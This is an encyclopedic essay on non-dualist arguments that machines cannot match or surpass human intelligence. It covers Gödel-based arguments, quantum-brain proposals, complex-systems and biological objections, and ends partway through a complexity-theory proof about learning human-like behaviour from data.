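# Arguments for limits on machine capability that do not rely on dualism

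## What the arguments claim and the starting point they share

Arguments for limits on machine capability are reasons to expect that artificial intelligence (AI) will never outperform people at nearly everything, will outperform them only in some fields, or will take a very long time to surpass them. The oldest are religious and rest on the belief that thinking belongs to the soul, which machines lack. Other sceptics accept that the physical brain does the thinking but still expect machines to fall short. Some suspect that the brain does things no computer can do, or that human abilities are too hard to learn from the data that exists. Others point to machines' lack of a body, the energy and money that each improvement takes, or the uneven abilities of present systems.

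The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) gives an example in a post about a talk by the philosopher of mind David Chalmers on machines that design better machines. "I am most certainly not invoking mysticism or dualism here", the blogger wrote. The blogger objected that computers had already passed the human mind in speed and power but were still nowhere near intelligent, so speed and power could not be what they lacked. The claim that computers are nowhere near intelligent has aged badly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists among the work of recent AI systems a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But the report supports the blogger's point about speed and power. It says that brute computing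 power fails on almost every problem of realistic size, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

### Dualism and physicalism

Dualism is the view that the mind is, or depends on, something non-physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) describes two forms. Substance dualism, the stronger form, holds that there are non-physical things, such as souls. Property dualism, the weaker form, holds that only physical things exist, but that some of them, such as people, have mental properties in addition to their physical ones.

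Physicalism, or materialism, is the view that minds are wholly physical. The philosopher David Lewis compared this to a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and two pictures can't differ in symmetry unless their dots differ somewhere. For a physicalist, thoughts are related to the physical world as symmetry is related to the dots. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 51% accepted or leaned towards materialism and 22% dualism, according to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003).

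If dualism is right and thinking needs a non-physical ingredient, engineers might never be able to supply it, however good their machines, because they work with matter. Physicalism removes that worry, but a physicalist can still doubt that silicon chips can do what neurons do, that anyone will find out how, or that the result will be affordable.

The debates over dualism and machine capability are only loosely linked. Chalmers helped revive property dualism in the 1990s, yet his paper *The Singularity* gives a formal argument that machines far more intelligent than people will exist within centuries unless something prevents it. The two positions are compatible because a property dualist can hold that physical law governs everything a brain does, and that a machine could therefore match the brain's performance whether or not the machine had experiences.

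Turing (1950) had already separated the religious objection from the rest. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, listed nine objections to thinking machines, and only one, the "theological objection", rests on the soul. He answered it on its own terms: an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, and so to a machine. Another of the nine appeals to telepathy, which he took surprisingly seriously. The remaining seven need nothing beyond ordinary physics:

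- The consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful.
- Mathematical logic sets limits on what any digital machine can answer.
- A machine would not feel anything.
- There will always be some task X that machines cannot do.
- Machines only do what people order them to do.
- The nervous system varies continuously, whereas a computer moves in discrete steps.
- No set of rules covers everything that people do.

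Turing thought that people who insisted that no machine could do some task X were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which were small and built for a single purpose. The 2009 argument from computer speed has the same weakness.

### The brain as an existence proof

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something of a certain kind exists, often without showing how to construct it. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. A human brain is a physical object of about 1.4 kilograms that can learn almost any subject, and people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method and the jet engine. So at least one arrangement of matter has general intelligence,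 and a physicalist cannot claim that no physical system could have it.

That argument does not mention computers. Chalmers extends it to them by adding the premises that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it (copy its workings in a computer), and that the emulation will be as intelligent as the original. A physicalist can accept that brains are physical and still reject any of these premises.

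The standard idealisation of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which follows fixed rules on discrete symbols and never runs out of memory. Genewein and colleagues assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They describe this as a widely accepted conjecture and note that the physicist Roger Penrose disputes it. Turing addressed a milder objection, that a discrete machine could never track a real nervous system because a tiny error in measuring one nerve impulse can change everything that follows. He replied that it need not track one. A continuous machine asked for the value of π might give a slightly different answer each time. A digital machine could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two apart. Turing's reply seems right for any process that a computer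 can approximate, but it would fail if Penrose were correct and the brain relied on physics that no computer can approximate.

The brain's existence does not prove that people can build its equal. Evolution produced the brain by trial and error, and Turing hoped that an experimenter, who can trace the cause of a weakness and choose a remedy, would work faster. But any beings able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere. Human existence is therefore poor evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence.

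Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto takes up this problem in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory* (2026). He asks what follows if producing organisms with human-level language is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. He argues that either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, or P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe it is false, but nobody has proved that. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the mathematics than to accept such an unlikely event. The choice is less clear than he suggests, because if our existence required such an event, we would find it in our past however unlikely it was. Intractability also concerns how the resources needed grow as problems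 get larger, and one species with brains of one size is little evidence about that growth.

The brain runs on about 17 watts, which shows that general intelligence can use little energy in living tissue. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, denies that this efficiency carries over to other materials. Her argument concerns what is feasible, not what computers could do in principle. She calls a system "practically medium independent" if engineers could feasibly run a formal description of it in a quite different material, and if that description is rich enough to account for its behaviour. She argues that brains fail this test because evolution favoured processes that save energy and material by exploiting the particular chemistry of neurons. Reproducing those processes in anything else would therefore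 take drastically more resources. She concludes that human-like AI will not arrive without dramatic advances in bioengineering or new kinds of hardware.

Her argument is stronger against copying the brain than against building a machine that gets the same results in a different way, which is what most AI developers are trying to do.

Finally, one example of human-level intelligence is no evidence about anything higher. The New Atlantis (2009) reports that Chalmers made a version of this point himself in the same talk. He argued that going beyond human level requires an "extendible method", one that keeps yielding more intelligence as people push it. Neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation qualifies, because reproduction just makes more humans and emulation makes a human in a computer.

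The case that machines can exceed human intelligence has to come from how computers differ from brains. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least for large groups of AI systems working together. They reason that a digital system can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, copy itself along with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of its copies. These advantages are real, but they mostly multiply abilities a system already has. Genewein and colleagues concede that running more copies of a system does not make any one copy more intelligent, and it is an open question how far a large organisation of copies would make up for that.

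### Human-level and superhuman

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different levels of capability in mind. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start, because existing models are already far better than people at many things.

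Their "artificial general superintelligence" (ASI) must meet a much higher standard. It must beat large groups of human experts at virtually every task that people care about, which rules out systems like AlphaGo, which defeated a world champion at Go but could do nothing else. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and do it perhaps ten times faster. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, and without a fixed date the experts could in theory match any ASI by first building one.

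Most of the sceptical arguments concern general superhuman capability, which means performing better than the best individual humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This level lies between the two definitions above. An argument can rule out one level without ruling out another. For example, limits on how fast experiments run might keep a machine from outperforming a whole research field without keeping it from outperforming each member of that field.

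Hassabis also defines AGI by a higher human standard than his colleagues do. He requires *all* the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including those behind the greatest individual achievements. He suggests training a system only on what people knew by 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Someone who doubts that AI will pass that test soon may still accept a forecast of AGI at the level of the median human.

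Genewein and colleagues ground their scale in a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's co-authors. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. The human level has no special place on this scale, so nothing in the measure suggests that progress should stop there. The measure has a theoretical maximum, an ideal agent named AIXI, which no computer can run. Algorithms exist that approach AIXI from below, but in their brute-force form they need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to gain score at a steady rate. A sceptic can accept the whole scale and still expect the climb to be ruinously expensive.

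### Four kinds of claim

People who say that AI "can't" do something may mean any of four things, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

- An impossibility claim is the claim that no machine of the relevant kind could ever reach a given ability. Penrose makes one. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what formal systems of logic can prove, that human understanding goes beyond any Turing machine, and he suspects that undiscovered physics in the brain accounts for the difference. Because he appeals to physics throughout, a physicalist can agree with him. A claim this strong needs a proof, and a single working machine would refute it.
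- A method claim is the claim that present methods cannot reach an ability, though others might. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that completing the phrase "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model, meaning a system that learns from text alone. They had the failures of a model named GPT-2 in front of them, and its successor GPT-3 could do such sums the same year. Even a correct method claim binds only for as long as developers keep to the method. Hassabis, for one, would not be surprised if AGI still needed a few breakthroughs, and his company is looking for them while it builds larger models.
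- A cost claim is the claim that an ability is reachable but slow or expensive to reach. Chirimuuta's argument is of this kind, although she adds that a cost on a cosmic scale, such as a planet-sized computer that uses all the sun's energy for a billion years, amounts to impossibility. Lesser costs can fall quickly. If the computing cost of a fixed task drops fourfold each year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. A cost claim needs a date to mean much.
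- An unevenness claim is the claim that AI will be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others for a long time. Hassabis gives the raw material for one when he observes that models able to solve Olympiad mathematics problems can slip on elementary sums if somebody rewords the question. The claim goes further than his observation, because it includes a prediction that such gaps will last.

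The discussion of each argument below ends with the kind of claim that the argument supports.

Guerzhoy offers a different classification, based on the theory of computation, of doubts about language models that write text one piece at a time. In his scheme, sceptics hold that human-level language is uncomputable; computable but intractable; tractable but unlearnable from a feasible amount of data; beyond what such models can represent; or not a computational process at all, so that expecting it of a model is a category error. In the first two groups, he separates those who say that human-level language is uncomputable or intractable, and so need a proof, from those who say only that it may be, which is a conjecture. He finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learning, including some that sound like claims of outright impossibility, and he disputes one published proof of that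 kind. His scheme works well for arguments about what a computation can achieve, but it has no category for energy or cost, and it covers the lack of a body only as a question of what a model can learn, or mean, without contact with the world.

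## The claim that brains do something no computer can

The boldest position in Guerzhoy's scheme is that human-level language is uncomputable. If that were true, faster chips and better training would not close the gap between people and digital machines. Writers have argued for such a gap from mathematical logic, the mathematics of complex systems, and biology. Most of them hold that the brain is purely physical.

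### Computability and the halting problem

A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input in a finite time. The definition sets no limit on how long the program takes or how much memory it uses, so a computable function may still take too long to compute in practice. If a function is uncomputable, no program on any digital machine can work out its value for every input.

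The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, given a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year may still stop later. Some cases are equivalent to difficult mathematical questions. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an eighteenth-century claim that no such number exists, is true.

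Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose one could, and call it H. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H predicts that the program would halt, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

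The theorem does not show that people can do more than machines. Programs can decide many particular cases, and nobody has shown that people could decide all of them. The claim that a limit applies only to machines requires evidence that people do something uncomputable.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to supply that evidence is an argument that the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published in 1961 and Penrose revived in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It uses a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough that a computer could check any proof in it. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

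Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system S that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because any given proof can be checked within S. That contradicts G, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

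1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic applies fixed operations to fixed starting assumptions, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can never produce.
3. A human can see that the sentence is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the human mind.

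If an engineer adds the missing sentence to the machine, the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own, and Lucas can repeat the argument. He offered it as a method for refuting any particular machine model of the mind, and did not claim that minds are better than machines in every respect.

Penrose's version uses halting. Let A be a program that detects computations that never stop, and suppose that A is sound: whenever A halts on a computation, that computation really does run forever. Number all the computations that take one number as input, and write C_q(n) for the qth computation running on the number n. If we use A only on cases of the form C_n(n), it needs just the number n as input, so it is also on the list, say as C_k. Running A on C_k(k) is therefore the same as running C_k(k). If this computation stopped, the soundness of A would imply that it never stops, which is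 a contradiction. So we know that C_k(k) runs forever, but A cannot detect this.

### Knowing that one is consistent

The third step is the weak point. Gödel's proof shows a human that if S is consistent, then G is true. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that ordinary arithmetic can prove this conditional too. Neither the human nor the system can conclude that G is true without knowing that S is consistent. Mathematicians have good grounds for trusting the usual axioms of arithmetic. But the argument concerns a system that would describe all of a person's own mathematical reasoning, and nobody has seen such a system, let alone checked it.

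Chalmers (1995) argues in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if human reasoning were a sound formal system, people could prove that their consistency implies their Gödel sentence, but could not prove either one on its own. People appear to be in this position, so Gödel's theorem gives no evidence that they are more than such a system.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, reviewing Roger Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* in 1995, imagines a program that simulates an ideal mathematician and is as long as the New York telephone book. People could write it down and still be unable to tell whether it proves only truths. Putnam points out that Penrose had considered programs simple enough to grasp completely and programs too long to write down, but not the ones in between. Large neural networks are now a familiar example of the in-between kind, since their developers have every number in the network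 on disk but cannot certify what it will output.

Lucas answered worries about complexity by saying that other mathematicians and computers could help work out the Gödel sentence of a very complicated system. This help would produce the sentence but would not show that the system was consistent, which is what people need to know.

Penrose (1996) replied to nine critics and accepted part of this. He firmly concluded only that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound, and he noted that none of the nine disputed this. He then argued that it is implausible that they use an algorithm whose soundness people could not know. If it consisted of axioms and rules, he argued, people would surely recognise each of them as valid. He added that natural selection could hardly have produced an algorithm for subtle higher mathematics, which our ancestors never needed.

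Chalmers answers the first of these points by noting that a simulation of a brain need not break down into recognisable axioms and rules. A formal system with the same output always exists, but its "rules" may be as complicated as the brain itself. The point about evolution applies to any explanation of mathematical talent. Penrose holds that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, with higher mathematics as a by-product, but a computable general capacity could have had the same by-product.

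Repeating Lucas's manoeuvre does not give people a clear advantage either. Mechanists reply, in Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), that a machine can add its own Gödel sentence, then the Gödel sentence of the result, and so on. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no algorithm fixed beforehand can carry this process through every possible stage. But that would separate people from machines only if people could do so, and Chalmers suspects that they too would eventually reach a step too complex for them.

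### Human error and the ideal mathematician

People also make mistakes, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An inconsistent system therefore proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument does not apply to it. Lucas replied that human contradictions are slips, which people withdraw when they notice them. Putnam pointed out that some programs also withdraw earlier answers, and that Gödel's theorem does not cover them.

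Penrose replies that he means an ideal, which is what mathematicians could establish in principle once they had corrected every error. This weakens the link to the brain, because physics has to explain the brains of actual mathematicians, who err. Penrose grants that it may seem reasonable to think actual mathematicians are computational even if the ideal is not, but he asks how they then come so close to it. A computable process that looks for and corrects errors could also come close.

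*Shadows of the Mind* contains a subtler argument that most critics missed. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that she proves only truths, so F must prove only truths. The same holds for F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it is supposed to capture all of her reasoning. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures her reasoning.

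Chalmers found no obvious flaw here, but he traced the contradiction to a different assumption, that she knows for certain that she is sound. His argument applies to any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of its own beliefs. If such a reasoner is certain of its own consistency and considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence", it can work out that believing the sentence would lead it into contradiction. It therefore decides that it does not believe the sentence, but that is what the sentence states, so it now believes the sentence. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so uncomputable powers would not help. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

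Penrose replied that the trouble disappears if the reasoner makes only claims of the form "this computation never stops", because the paradoxical sentence does not have that form. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts every true claim of this kind and no false ones, and can safely trust itself. Such a reasoner is logically possible, but by definition it can solve the halting problem, and nothing in his reply shows that people resemble it.

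In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. Not all logicians who reject the anti-mechanist argument are defending AI. Feferman, for example, thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible but found that Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view.

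Even if the argument worked, it would show only that each machine fails to prove one very unusual sentence about itself, and the machine could still outperform people at nearly everything else. To get a limit that matters for general superhuman capability, Penrose needs his broader claim that understanding is uncomputable, so that sensitive enough questioning would expose a computer that lacked it. Feferman similarly thought that machines could not share the insight that guides mathematicians, who do not search blindly through all possible proofs. This broader claim can be tested against behaviour, and it has fared badly, since AI systems on ordinary digital hardware found important new proofs in 2026 without searching blindly.

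### Uncomputable physics in the brain

On Putnam's reading, Lucas concluded that the mind is a mystery that studying the brain as a physical object does little to explain. Penrose, by contrast, still believes that the brain is physical but no longer believes that physics is computable. He recalls being an atheist with no taste for mysticism, and holding something close to a strong belief in AI until a course on Gödel's theorem at Cambridge in the early 1950s changed his mind.

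Penrose thinks known physics cannot explain how brains do something no computer can, because a computer can in principle simulate known physics. He therefore looks to a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Quantum theory allows a particle or a larger system to be in a superposition, a combination of several states. Penrose proposes that superpositions are unstable and collapse by themselves at a rate that depends on gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses such collapses in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

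This argument needs separate support for the claims that superpositions last long enough in the brain to matter, that they influence how neurons fire, and that their collapse follows an uncomputable law. Penrose admitted in 1996 that the theory containing this law had yet to be discovered and that his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable were far from conclusive. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can calculate anything that a quantum computer can, though sometimes more slowly. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (Rucker, 2020) dismisses the Gödel argument as fallacious but treats the idea of a quantum brain as a completely separate issue. If the brain did turn out to be a quantum computer, engineers could build quantum computers too.

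The physicist Max Tegmark disputed the first link in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000). Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions (decoherence), and the brain is warm, wet and crowded. Tegmark calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues recalculated the figure for microtubules in 2002 and got up to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still ten times too short for the fastest of these processes.

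Later experiments have not confirmed the proposal. In *Underground Test of Gravity-Related Wave Function Collapse* (2021), Donadi and colleagues searched beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravity-related collapse should produce, and their results ruled that version out. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they could do so through ordinary chemistry, which is computable.

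A physicalist who accepts every step of this argument is committed only to a limit on digital machines. If a brain can use uncomputable physics, another physical device might too.

### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, do not need new physics. Jobst Landgrebe runs a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They hold that everything consists of elementary particles and obeys the known forces, and they see themselves as successors to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, with mathematics in place of his phenomenology. Their argument has four premises:

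1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system, and the brain and nervous system form one.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that human-level AI will never be possible, and that machines will not reach even the general intelligence of a crow. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument and applies it to large language models such as ChatGPT.

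Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system by seven features, according to Simon (2023) in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The system's parts and boundaries change over time. Its parts play different roles, which may also change. All four fundamental forces are at work in it, and a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on a shifting context, its average past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Weather and stock markets are examples. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, counts every conversation as a complex system too, and argues that nobody can collect representative data on a system whose behaviour has no stable statistical pattern.

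In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, objects to the second premise. He distinguishes simulation, which is producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulation, which is following the same procedure in detail. He argues that an AI needs only simulation, just as aeroplanes fly without copying feathers. The simulation only has to fall within the range of human ability, since people differ and make mistakes.

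He also objects to the fourth premise. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. But Turing's proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. Rapaport finds nothing comparable in their book, only a survey of existing methods that fail and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no breakthrough will come. This supports the claim that nobody knows how to do it, which is weaker than the claim that nobody ever could. He also notices that they come close to making unpredictability part of the definition of a complex system. The textbook they rely on describes complex systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

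Simon argues that a new system with human-level intelligence may be possible even if an exact forecast of one person's brain is not. Nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane now at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that produce realistic hurricanes. Simon also considers the argument that machines could not cope with a world full of complex systems. People cope with hurricanes partly by consulting imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are good enough for coping, machines can have them too, and if they are not, people do not cope either.

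Simon takes seriously a more defensible version of the claim, that human intelligence may depend on the brain's complexity, so that a simpler system could not match it. He replies that computers can run systems with most or all of the seven features. For example, Conway's Game of Life produces intricate, shifting patterns from simple rules on a grid of cells, and training a neural network can be chaotic. How much the brain uses its complexity remains an open question.

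Chatbots' record in conversation counts heavily against the original argument. If conversations are complex systems and no adequate model of a complex system is possible, chatbots should fail at them. In 2024 Smith listed producing and interpreting language among the few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI had already succeeded, yet maintained in the same paper that such models cannot handle conversation. He expected AI never to succeed at others, including settling disputes, reading medical scans, managing companies and anything creative. The success with language shows that a system can learn to do something well without its designers having a predictive theory of it, which undermines the third premise. The argument still makes a strong case against copying a particular person's mind exactly, as some advocates of digital immortality hope to do.

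### Living things and relevance

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue from biology that general intelligence depends on noticing affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to a creature with goals. A screwdriver can drive a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or serve as a weapon. Nobody can list all its uses beforehand, because they depend on goals and situations that have not yet arisen. They hold that an algorithm can deal only with possibilities somebody has defined for it, and so cannot find new uses as organisms do.

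It is plausible that nobody could list every use of a screwdriver. The inference from this to a limit on algorithms is much weaker, because a program can generate things that nobody listed. A chess program finds moves that its programmers never considered. Roli and his co-authors can answer that chess has a fixed set of legal moves, whereas the uses of a screwdriver have no fixed limit. But a person's muscles also allow only a certain range of movements, and every new use of a screwdriver is a new combination of them. A robot with motors and cameras is in a similar position, and neither the person nor the robot needs a list of uses to find a new one.

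Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of everyday objects such as a rope and a pencil. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human answers matched or beat theirs. Naming a use in writing is easier than spotting one during a practical task, and the chatbots had learned from a great deal of human writing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that algorithms cannot find uses they were not given.

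*Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (Jaeger et al., 2024) argues that before a creature can apply any rule, it has to turn a vague predicament into a definite problem by picking out what matters from the unlimited number of things it could attend to. According to the paper, even bacteria do this, because a living thing constantly builds and maintains itself, which makes some things good or bad for it. The paper argues that no formal description can capture this process completely, and that cognition is therefore not computation.

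A computer has no metabolism to keep going, and the argument gives a good reason to think that things do not matter to it as they matter to a bacterium. This difference in why a system attends to something implies a difference in behaviour only if we also assume that a system without needs of its own cannot learn what is relevant to people who have them. Training on human examples and feedback is meant to teach this. It works imperfectly, but its failures could support a claim about all algorithms only if they persisted under every method of training.

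### The kind of claim that remains

All these writers make impossibility claims, but only Penrose's would, if he could establish its premises, rule out digital machines that match human behaviour. His argument rests on an invalid step and on physics that nobody has found. Landgrebe and Smith's arguments support the claim that exact copies of individual brains are impossible. For AI, they show at most that designers cannot build general intelligence by writing down a predictive theory of the brain. The biological arguments also limit one method, building systems that work only with categories and goals their designers fixed in advance. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman state their conclusion as a limit on the current algorithmic approach to AI, which leaves open whether an artificial system that maintained itself as organisms do could escape it.

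## The claim that human-like ability cannot feasibly be learned from data

Many sceptics accept that the brain computes, and that a computer could in principle do the same, but doubt that anyone could find the right program. The most ambitious argument of this kind is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, with Guest and other colleagues. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, but present a mathematical proof that learning human-like abilities from human data would take an astronomical amount of time and data, whatever the method. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that cognitive scientists should stop treating such systems as models of the mind.

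### Hard problems and reductions

The proof uses computational complexity theory, which measures the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient she likes makes one decision per ingredient, so doubling the ingredients doubles the work. But flavours interact, and pineapple may ruin the sun-dried tomatoes. If she looks for the best combination by checking every one, 30 ingredients give her 2³⁰ − 1 salads, or about 1.07 billion, which would take 34 years at one per second. A machine that assessed a billion salads per second would need 13 days for 50 ingredients, 37 years for 60 and 37,000 years for 70.

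A problem belongs to the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat these problems as tractable. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find out whether any salad scores above 50 for taste, but it is easy to check the score of a given salad. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm.

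A reduction is a method for solving one problem using a solver for another. If problem Y reduces to problem X, a fast solver for X yields a fast solver for Y, so X is at least as hard as Y. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. To prove that a new problem is hard, theorists therefore show that a problem already known to be hard reduces to it.

### The learning problem

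Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They describe each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour b as a string of bits from a fixed set B. For each situation, some subset B_s of the behaviours is appropriate, meaning that people might behave that way. A probability distribution D generates pairs of situations and behaviours, and Ingenia can draw samples from it. She also has a limit K on the length of her program, which represents the computer memory she can afford. Her task, which they name AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A no longer than K such that

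Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves appropriately in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a randomly picked behaviour is appropriate, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. Ingenia only needs to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

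This is a very weak requirement. Suppose the only behaviours are "yes" and "no", one of them is appropriate in each situation, and ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n². For situations of 100 bits, Ingenia needs a program that is right 50.01% of the time, and she needs to find such a program in only 1 of every 10,000 attempts.

Other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. Her data contains no errors or sampling bias, she may use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The program may even run quickly, so the difficulty does not come from slow thinking. Real engineers have messier data and want much better results, so Van Rooij and her co-authors infer that if Ingenia's problem is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

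### The proof

The proof starts from a problem that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies a source of examples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a label y that is either 0 or 1, together with a length limit k. One of two cases holds, and the problem is to decide which:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- **Chance:** no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

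With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the extra term in the second case is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The two cases are almost as far apart as they can be, but *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that telling them apart is NP-hard.

Now suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. It could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string x as a situation, each label y as the appropriate behaviour, and k as the length limit K.
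2. Run M on samples from the source to get a program A.
3. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, a suitable program exists, so each run of M has probability at least δ(n) of producing one that beats chance by the required margin. If δ(n) is 1/n², the probability that n³ runs all fail is about e⁻ⁿ, which is negligible. In the chance case, no program within the length limit can clearly beat chance, so M cannot produce one. Every step takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

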